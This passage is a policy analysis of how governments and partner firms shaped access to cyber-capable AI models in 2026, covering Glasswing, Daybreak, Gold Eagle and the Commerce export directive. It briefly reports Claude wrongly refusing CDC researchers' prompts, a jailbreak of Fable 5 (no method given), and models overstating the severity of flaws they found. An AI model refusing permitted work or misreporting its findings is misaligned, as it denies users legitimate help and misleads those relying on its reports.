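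A developer may also not feel free to ignore advice from a large customer that can restrict its business. The Anthropic dispute wasn't about cyber tiers, but it shows that refusing such a customer can hurt a developer. The California court concluded that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. According to Mondaq, the D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The D.C. Circuit's conclusion is more worrying for a developer deciding whether to reject an agency's suggestion about access, because it means a private refusal could be enough to prompt action against it.

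Seventeen former national security officials raised a similar concern in an October brief to the D.C. Circuit. They argued that no company can keep a commitment to safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as an example of how excluding Anthropic could harm national security.

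OpenAI's discounts might make agencies less willing to criticise the company, but this seems a smaller risk because the agreement has no minimum commitment and an unhappy agency can leave.

Developers still have good reason to ask users for advice. Users know best what defenders need, because they find problems that an adviser with no stake in the product would probably miss. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to change what the model would do for the CDC, so that it would suit the agency's work.

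The episode seems to have hurt Anthropic later in court. Steptoe reports that the D.C. Circuit relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the CDC. The California court had found no evidence that the CDC was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the issue. The D.C. Circuit thus treated a problem that one agency had helped fix as support for another agency's decision to exclude the company. A developer that notices this might loosen its safeguards to avoid a record of refusals, even where it thinks the safeguards are justified.

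Users also know much more about their own work than about other people's. The CDC could tell Anthropic which of its prompts Claude had wrongly refused, but it had no special knowledge of whether a bank or a foreign ministry should get the same version. Agencies could reduce the conflict by having one group of officials apply for access and another advise on the tiers. OpenAI and Anthropic could also record whether an agency that advised them was a customer or applicant at the time.

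## Commercial firms as advisers, partners and early users

Companies that advise a developer on access often want access themselves, as government agencies do, but unlike most agencies they also compete with the organisations left out. In June, Anthropic said it was expanding Project Glasswing after "several weeks of close collaboration" with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Firms already in the programme therefore had some part in the expansion, but Anthropic didn't say what any of them had recommended.

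OpenAI is less specific, saying only that "major commercial entities" informed its action plan. These were probably the companies in its access programme, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

### Which firms got in

Glasswing's eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Most make products that many other organisations depend on. JPMorganChase was the only bank. Anthropic didn't name the 40 or so other organisations that got access to the model at the same time.

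On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. This estimate is the closest thing to a published admission rule for Glasswing, but outsiders can't check how Anthropic applied it, because it didn't name the new members either. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that they included Samsung and NATO. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, citing the same newspaper, reported new partners in Britain, Japan, India and several EU countries.

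OpenAI named all 17 companies on its first list, in April:

- Eight were financial firms: Bank of America, BlackRock, BNY, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and US Bank.
- Seven sell security or networking products: Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, iVerify, Palo Alto Networks, SpecterOps and Zscaler.
- The other two were NVIDIA and Oracle.

The list included no hospital, power company or water utility. In August, OpenAI announced a partnership programme with 16 security providers. CyberScoop reports that they include IBM, Accenture, KPMG and Sophos. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are also in the programme, so all three have had early access from both developers and can build OpenAI's models into their services.

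### What each side gives the other

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview. After the credits run out, it charges partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In return, partners test the model on their own systems, some of which Anthropic could not examine from outside. They also made a weak commitment to share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able".

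The partners' experience produced tools and a specification that other firms could use. In May, Anthropic began offering qualifying customers the tools it and its partners had used with the model, including a set of reusable instructions and software for mapping a company's code. Cisco published its own specification for a system that evaluates code.

Anthropic at first put tighter limits on what partners could tell outsiders. On 18 May it began letting them share threat information with others who might have similar vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). A large bank that found a flaw in widely used payment software could then, for example, warn a small bank running the same product. The change probably helped organisations outside Glasswing more than adding a few partners would have.

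OpenAI gives its partners access and technical support, and says the partners will help it "learn from real-world use" and improve its safety systems. OpenAI announced in April that it had also committed $10 million in API credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws. The first recipients were Socket and Semgrep, which work on software supply chain security, and the research firms Calif and Trail of Bits.

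A firm that uses the model every day can tell the developer which legitimate requests the safeguards block, but it is less likely to report that its own access is too broad. Neither developer appears to have published a list of changes that partners asked for, so it's hard to tell how much of this feedback went beyond ordinary product support.

### How the banks came in

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned bank chief executives on 7 April. Regulators consider all of their banks systemically important, meaning that the failure of one could damage the whole financial system. Those called included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg Government. Jamie Dimon couldn't attend. His bank, JPMorgan, was the one that already had Mythos Preview through Glasswing.

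Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence showed that the concern was about the financial system, not the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Regulators abroad reacted similarly. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major lenders on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting.

Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the Washington meeting on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). He described a warning to the banks and didn't suggest anyone had asked them who else should get the model.

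Hassett also told Fox that Anthropic was "agreeing to hold back the public release of the model" until officials had "figured everything out". In its announcement, Anthropic had tied a wider release to better safeguards and mentioned no such agreement. Hassett may have been describing Anthropic's own decision as a concession to the government. If there was an agreement, officials had more influence over the April release than Anthropic's account suggests.

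Bloomberg named five banks whose chiefs were summoned to the meeting. Nine days later, all of them except Wells Fargo were on OpenAI's list. The warning may have led the banks to sign up, but some had probably begun the process before the meeting, since OpenAI's programme started in February and large banks take time to approve new software.

Almost half the companies on its list were already financial firms when the action plan named finance as OpenAI's first priority sector. The plan gives sensible reasons for the choice, but the choice also matched what OpenAI had already done. Large banks are unusually easy customers to start with because they have big security teams and can pay.

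### Routes for organisations too small to take part

OpenAI's action plan named four kinds of intermediary for small organisations: managed security providers (firms that run security for their clients), sector bodies, major security vendors and programmes supported by CISA.

OpenAI has done the most to develop access through vendors and managed providers. ITPro reported that OpenAI's partner programme first let firms use GPT-5.5 in their own security products. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced an expansion of the programme on 10 August. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, a vendor can either build the model into a product that does a limited set of tasks or have its trained staff use the model and give the customer the result.

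Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described a similar plan eleven days later. A hospital, for example, might use a partner's product that runs Mythos 5 in the background and returns a list of suggested patches. The hospital can't prompt the model directly, so an attacker who broke into its account couldn't simply ask for an exploit. Using intermediaries is therefore safer than giving every small organisation a permissive model. The hospital also doesn't need an AI specialist.

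There is little evidence yet on how well these routes work. OpenAI and Anthropic have announced partners, products and budgets, but they don't appear to have published how many small hospitals or utilities they have reached this way, or how many flaws those organisations have fixed.

The sector bodies have at least passed on information. WaterISAC, which shares security information with water utilities, published a notice about the government's Gold Eagle programme two days after its launch (*White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, 2026). But a notice doesn't give a utility a model or the staff to install patches. There seems to be no public example of a small operator that has benefited from OpenAI's models through a CISA-supported programme.

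OpenAI's $1 billion commitment in September is its largest attempt to reach these organisations. *OpenAI launches Daybreak for frontline defenders* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that it covers access, training and technical support for groups such as water systems, electric grid operators and community banks. The programme starts in the United States, and OpenAI intends the money to be used over six months, which would take it to about March 2027 (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands*). So the lack of results by early December doesn't show that the programme has failed.

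Small organisations may gain more when their software suppliers have access to Mythos. If the company that makes a utility's control software uses Mythos to find and fix a flaw, every utility using that software can install the fix without dealing with Anthropic. Anthropic said many of its June additions were vendors of this kind. Someone at each utility still has to install the update.

### Sharing between laboratories, and Gold Eagle

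Attackers can move to Anthropic after OpenAI removes them, or use both companies' models at once. OpenAI's action plan therefore proposed that developers warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, sharing patterns of misuse and details of attackers' tactics and infrastructure.

Such warnings could improve vetting, because one developer might recognise an applicant that another had already caught. But if one company wrongly flagged a legitimate researcher, that researcher might lose access everywhere and never learn why. In the plan, OpenAI says it wants to support this sharing, but there appears to be no public case of a warning through the Forum changing who got a model.

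The June order called for a coordination group to deal with vulnerabilities, and the White House announced that group, Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it with companies that volunteer, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

Gold Eagle receives reports of flaws found with AI, checks them and merges duplicates. It then sends the confirmed flaws to software makers through a disclosure platform that CISA already used. It also coordinates scanning by federal agencies. This work is useful because AI tools now produce far more reports than software makers can handle.

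The White House said in July that Gold Eagle was already taking in vulnerabilities. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the announcement didn't name the participants or the AI developers that would provide models. McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* adds that the system wasn't open to the public, and that it was unclear whether only government and critical infrastructure could use it. Anthropic said in August that it supported Gold Eagle but didn't explain how.

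Gold Eagle has no publicly known role in deciding who gets access to a model. Its data could still inform that decision, since they should show which software has the most serious unpatched flaws and which maintainers most need help.

### What partners found, and who checked

Cloudflare, one of Glasswing's first partners, had found 2,000 bugs by 22 May, 400 of them of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare's staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers did.

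Partners had reported about 10,000 high- and critical-severity flaws by then, and the firms that used the model counted most of these themselves. Outsiders can't check a firm's total for private software. The totals could still be accurate, and Cloudflare knows its own code better than an outsider would.

Mozilla's result is stronger. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. It had to spend its own time on the repairs, so it had little reason to count false alarms.

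The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, which it tracks separately from partners' private code. Anthropic (2026) reports on this work as of 2 November.

| Stage | Number | Who made the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 | Claude models |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Six security firms that Anthropic engaged |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | The same firms |
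| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | The same firms |
| Reported without that independent check | 3,225 | Anthropic |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers, as far as Anthropic knows |

The firms confirmed 94% of the possible flaws they reviewed, but they reviewed only about one in six. They prioritized those that looked most serious, so the rate may not hold for the rest. Nearly two-thirds of the reports that maintainers received hadn't gone through the firms.

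In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined Anthropic's public ledger after about five months. Garrity found that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger showed 202. Claude also seemed to overstate the severity of its findings. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

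Anthropic's own reviewers had found a similar problem in May. Mythos Preview had rated all the flaws they examined as high or critical, but they confirmed that only 62% were. Anthropic doesn't say who rated the partners' 10,000 flaws. If the partners relied on the model and it was wrong about as often, the number of high or critical flaws would be closer to 6,000.

Anthropic has since corrected some of its figures. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) says that three totals fell in November because many reported findings were duplicates and because Anthropic stopped counting some that it had withdrawn. The corrections support Garrity's doubts about the totals. They also show an advantage of publishing a ledger, which let Garrity check Anthropic's claims. OpenAI has recruited more than 30 open-source projects, including Python and cURL, to its Patch the Planet programme but doesn't appear to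 publish a comparable record.

### Is early access an unfair advantage?

A security company that gets a strong model months before its rivals do can repair its own products first, train its staff on the model and design new services around it. Anthropic's choice of companies also helped some of its own competitors. Google and Microsoft, which develop their own AI models, both received Mythos Preview as launch partners. Both companies and Amazon also offer it to other participants through their cloud services.

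There are no public figures on how much business firms have won through early access. Their advantage shrank in October, when Anthropic opened its Mythos models to more defenders, but a six-month lead is long in a market where customers sign contracts for several years.

The developers reply that the defenders who protect the most people should get access first. This argument works best for companies that maintain widely used software. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, its competitors' customers are safer too. The argument is weaker for a security vendor, whose improved product protects only the organisations that buy it, and for a bank, which mostly protects its own customers. A rule based on the number of people protected also favours large companies, because a new firm has few customers even if its product is better.

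Developers could keep most of the benefit by giving firms early access to repair their own software, and letting them sell new services only once their rivals can also apply. Both developers already treat these as separate permissions. But OpenAI announced its 16 security providers as a group, and a vendor outside the group had to wait for OpenAI to consider its application.

The same conflict of interest affects advice. A vendor that helps Anthropic decide who should join next has a reason to suggest its customers and leave out its competitors. Nothing public suggests that any partner did this. But a company left out of the June expansion can't see who joined or who recommended them, so it would have trouble raising the issue.

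### Maintainers and small vendors

Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and their software runs inside the products of much richer companies. Glasswing included them through the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups. However, most maintainers first encountered the programme when they received bug reports.

Some software maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. High- and critical-severity flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the cURL project, received five findings from Mythos Preview, and his project had to investigate all of them. Garrity reports that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

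The maintainers' request is one of the few pieces of outside advice that Anthropic has made public. It concerned the pace of reports rather than who should have the model, but each new organisation that scans open-source code with Mythos can add to the same volunteers' work. A developer that widens access without paying for repairs may therefore leave more known flaws unpatched.

In August, Anthropic announced another $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security, including patching. The credits can pay for a model to draft a fix but not for a maintainer's time to review it. Cash would help more with review, which is delaying the patches.

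Maintainers can now apply for access themselves, and small security firms can seek Red Team Access. Anthropic accepts a firm's recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability as evidence of skill. A small firm without that or a similar credential must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show recent work for a client. These requirements are reasonable ways to keep out impostors, but a start-up founded this summer by two good researchers would have to wait until next year unless one of them first found a vulnerability that was credited to the firm.

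## When the government directed who got access: June and July 2026

Through the spring, OpenAI and Anthropic were free to ignore the advice that officials and partner firms gave them about early users. In June they lost some of that freedom. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models on 12 June, and about two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers. President Trump had signed an order on 2 June that called for a regular process for such decisions, but agencies had until August to design it.

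### What the June order provides

Section 2 of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) is mostly about repairing software. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form the vulnerability clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. The White House announced Gold Eagle twelve days after the deadline listed by the Congressional Research Service.

Section 3, on the models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop their classified tests and to set the threshold that the NSA's director uses to decide which models are covered. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so developers have no right to see them.

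The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework together with AI developers. A developer that joins can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under terms that protect the developer's secrets
- work with the government to select "trusted partners", which get the model early so that they can secure critical infrastructure.

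BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the signed text with a draft from May. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to the officials the agencies must consult. Ten days later, Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models under a different law.

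### When the 30 days run

Under the order, the government gets access to models for up to 30 days "before they [the developers] plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as the first trusted partner. AsiaOne and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) place the review later, before a model's public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) reads the order as placing the review before release to other trusted partners, and treats the reports of a review before public release as a mistake.

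Suppose a developer plans to give a model to several banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Under the actual text, government access could begin on 1 September, 30 days before the banks get the model. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, government access would begin on 2 October, a day after the banks got the model.

The order doesn't set a length for the partner stage or specify what happens if a developer wants to skip it and release a model directly to the public. Just Security points out that the government and a developer could limit a model to their chosen partners indefinitely. The developer would have to agree, though, and a company that has spent heavily on a model usually wants to sell it widely.

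The order also doesn't define "trusted partner". Developers "collaborate" with the government to select these partners, which could mean that officials comment on the developer's list or that they can remove names from it. The order has no rule for disagreements, so it is unclear from the text whether developers need the government's approval or only have to consult it.

### The clause against mandatory licensing

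Under section 3(c), nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing an AI model. White House officials have cited the clause as proof that companies can still release what they like.

The clause limits only what agencies can do under section 3, and another part of the order preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Commerce could therefore require a licence under export-control law without breaching the clause. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the June restrictions a "stark contradiction" of the order. They do contradict the policy the clause expresses, but probably not its legal terms.

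A developer couldn't enforce the clause in any case, because under Section 5(c) the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public days before the directive. It was essentially Mythos 5 with added safeguards, and the government had seen it before release, according to HSF Kramer. The dispute began when someone found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards.

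*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Sacks claimed the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find.

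Reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies its computing power and was a Glasswing launch partner. If the reports are right, one of the most consequential warnings from a commercial partner in 2026 went to the government as well as the developer, and the government acted on it after the developer refused to.

The public evidence on the jailbreak's severity favours Anthropic. According to AsiaOne, Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* cites another researcher who had seen the findings and thought the testers were asking what ordinary defenders would ask. But the government may have had unpublished evidence, and a more skilled attacker may find serious flaws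 with a jailbreak that yielded minor ones in one test.

Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June and had 90 minutes to comply. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that Anthropic needed "an individually-validated license" before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions.

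Anthropic couldn't keep serving only American users because it had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, because the letter also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone and asked Amazon's cloud service to do the same in all regions.

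The letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees too. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could keep some researchers away from the model they were supposed to repair.

Anthropic called the episode a "misunderstanding". It argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to LBC. Anthropic reasoned that testers find jailbreaks in all models, so no developer could keep one on sale if a single narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw it.

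### Mythos 5 returns first, then Fable 5

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter that Lutnick sent on 26 June. Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 without a licence, but only to organisations named in the letter's Annex A and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

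Annex A is the strongest evidence of government control over a partner list in 2026. Anthropic had previously chosen who joined Glasswing, but an organisation missing from the annex couldn't use Mythos 5 even if Anthropic wanted it to. Anthropic may have proposed some or all of the names, but neither it nor Commerce seems to have disclosed how the list was drawn up.

Fable 5 stayed offline, even though Anthropic had designed it as the safer model. This was probably because anyone could sign up for Fable and try the jailbreak, while Commerce could vet the other model's short list of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

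Lutnick wrote that Commerce had assessed the risk of diversion (the model reaching people who shouldn't have it) and was satisfied with the safeguards. He also wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models. According to Axios, it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns.

On 30 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models in a letter that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to security commitments by Anthropic. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

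In the meantime, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Commerce imposes another similar restriction, Anthropic may be able to keep serving its American users.

### How OpenAI came to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI shared its plans for GPT-5.6 with the government before launching the model. A source told Axios that the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, and had let the White House preview its capabilities.

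Two White House offices, ONCD and OSTP, asked OpenAI to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Gold (2026) reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model on par with Mythos.

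OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone at launch, but on 26 June it began the limited preview instead. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives the government's request as the reason, but also describes the phased release as OpenAI's own precaution. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, had found parts of an exploit but hadn't produced a complete working one. OpenAI rated Sol below Critical, but admitted that tests couldn't show every way people might use it.

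OpenAI also planned to keep testing the safeguards during the preview, so the delay was somewhat useful to the company. It still objected because the process kept the model from defenders and foreign partners who needed it.

On 7 July, a source told Axios that OpenAI had a "green light" for a general release. CAISI had done additional testing, and OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A White House official rejected the "green light" description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

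OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive".

Of the known cases in 2026, this comes closest to government testing affecting the release of a cyber-capable model. But the White House asked for the limit before CAISI finished its additional tests, and CAISI doesn't appear to have published the results. OpenAI hasn't listed the changes either, so Altman could have meant a serious repair to the safeguards or small adjustments.

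### Who chose the GPT-5.6 partners

OpenAI has described the government's part in the customer list in three ways. It wrote in its public post that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean only that officials knew the names. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it shared names and the government gave feedback. Altman went further in a memo to staff, writing that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to The Information.

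Altman's memo is probably the best guide to how the arrangement worked, because he was telling employees what to expect and had little reason to exaggerate the government's power over his own company. Roytburg and Nolan also report that OpenAI said customers must first be cleared by the government.

These accounts can all be true of the same list, because a company can send names, receive comments and then remove every customer that officials object to. The government was giving advice if OpenAI could have admitted a customer despite an objection. There is no public example of OpenAI doing so, or of the government objecting to a name.

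### The CNBC report on future releases

On 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration was taking control of access to future models as well. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government had begun dictating which companies and other organisations could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had made until then (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, reposted by ChinaTechNews.com).

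Other outlets retold the story with varying certainty. The Greek site Reporter.gr wrote that the White House could gain a decisive role in approving early users, and that Glasswing and Daybreak might need its consent if the plan went ahead. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* said without qualification that partner lists would need government approval. Both articles rely on CNBC's report, so neither independently confirms it.

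Quartz (2026) cites a single CNBC source as saying that Gold Eagle would approve partners. This is doubtful, because the June order assigns the Gold Eagle clearinghouse to work on software flaws and leaves the selection of partners to the separate framework in section 3. The source may have confused the two, or the administration may have considered giving Gold Eagle a role that isn't in the order.

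A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. This doesn't fully contradict CNBC's sources, who were talking about which organisations get a model early. Officials could vet those organisations without approving a release.

The general claim is more plausible than the detail about Gold Eagle, because the government had just controlled the list for Mythos 5 and, by Altman's account, the one for GPT-5.6. But two anonymous sources are weak evidence for a permanent policy. The framework agencies completed in early August might settle the question, but the White House showed it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

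### The legal basis for the Anthropic directive

Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which says that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect without the public comment period that a new regulation normally requires, and BIS has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes extending export controls to AI models and access to them as unprecedented.

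Export law can also apply inside the United States. If an American company gives controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in Texas, the regulations treat this as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export". Commerce used this rule to apply export controls to foreign users in the United States.

A deemed export occurs only if the company "releases" technology or source code to the foreign person. An AI company probably doesn't do this when it answers a prompt, because the user sees a reply while the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and that BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology isn't a release. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which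 suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

Some of the provisions cited in the letter fit better than others. One lets agencies set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, which could plausibly cover an AI model. Another concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied to foreign nationals from all countries, even close allies such as Britain and Canada.

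Commerce could reply that access to a model can give away the technology. A rival can collect a vast number of the model's answers and use them to train its own model to imitate the original, a technique called distillation. According to the Harvard essay, this argument probably wouldn't persuade a court, because the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

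Rozenshtein suggests another theory, in which some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain what someone needs to develop tools for a cyberattack. This avoids the problem of release, since the user does receive the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular kinds of answer, and most Fable users never ask for anything like an exploit.

On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible. The Harvard essay, which calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain", is better informed because it was written when the letter's text was available. No court is known to have ruled on the question.

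### Why courts have had little say

Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets judges strike down an agency's decision as arbitrary. A challenger can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. But it would be hard to win solely on Anthropic's main complaint, which was that the jailbreak was minor and the response excessive.

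Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform, and argued that the government had gone beyond the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce lifted the restriction a week later, which removed most of the need for an urgent ruling.

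Anthropic negotiated instead of suing over the export restrictions, and HSF Kramer suggests that this may work better than litigation for other companies. The restrictions lasted 18 days, while in the separate supply-chain dispute Anthropic waited from March until August for the ruling reported in NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But negotiating leaves the legal question open, so Commerce can send the next company a similar letter.

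The limits on access to GPT-5.6 would have been even harder to challenge in court, because OpenAI agreed to a request and there was no order for a judge to strike down. A bank that officials kept off the customer list would probably never have found out, and the June order gives it no right to an explanation or an appeal.

There was little checking inside the government either. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the restrictions on Anthropic hadn't gone through an interagency review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026). In a review, other agencies might have raised the problem of foreign staff or warned that allied defenders would lose the model too.

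### Is this licensing in all but name?

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Required a licence for foreign nationals, backed by penalties | Asked for a limited preview |
| Who acted | Commerce | ONCD and OSTP, with Lutnick also involved |
| When | Days after release | Before release |
| Reason | None in the letter; the administration cited a jailbreak | "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source |
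| Who had access in the meantime | Nobody for two weeks, then organisations in Annex A for Mythos 5 | Roughly 20 customers |
| End of the restriction | 30 June | 9 July |

A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal. By this definition, Commerce required Anthropic to have a licence for 18 days, at least for foreign users. OpenAI needed no licence, because releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June would have broken no known law. The argument about "de facto" licensing is therefore about whether OpenAI could realistically have refused.

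Critics from different political camps think OpenAI couldn't refuse the government. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, has described an informal regime without consistent rules or firm limits. The Center for American Progress argues that the government didn't need to repeat its threat because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

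Critics worry mainly about favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart, without the public finding out. There is no sign that anything like this has happened. But secret lists are a problem even when officials choose sensibly, because outsiders can't tell a sensible list from a corrupt one.

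Large developers may not mind such a system as much as they claim. Just Security argues that it suits established companies, which have access to the White House and can help design the rules, while smaller rivals struggle to catch up. OpenAI objected to making the process permanent, which is evidence against this view, but it had also argued that no developer should decide alone who gets a powerful model.

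Defenders of the administration argue that the risks were urgent. In Sacks' account, the export control was a last resort after Anthropic prioritized keeping its consumer model on sale over safety. If a jailbreak did turn a public model into an effective weapon, waiting months for a new regulation would have been irresponsible. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

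They also have some evidence that OpenAI took part willingly. The company was discussing the release with officials before the Anthropic directive, and the source who spoke to Axios said the government was responding to the model's strength, not becoming stricter in general. OpenAI called the preview the best route to a wide release, which came within two weeks.

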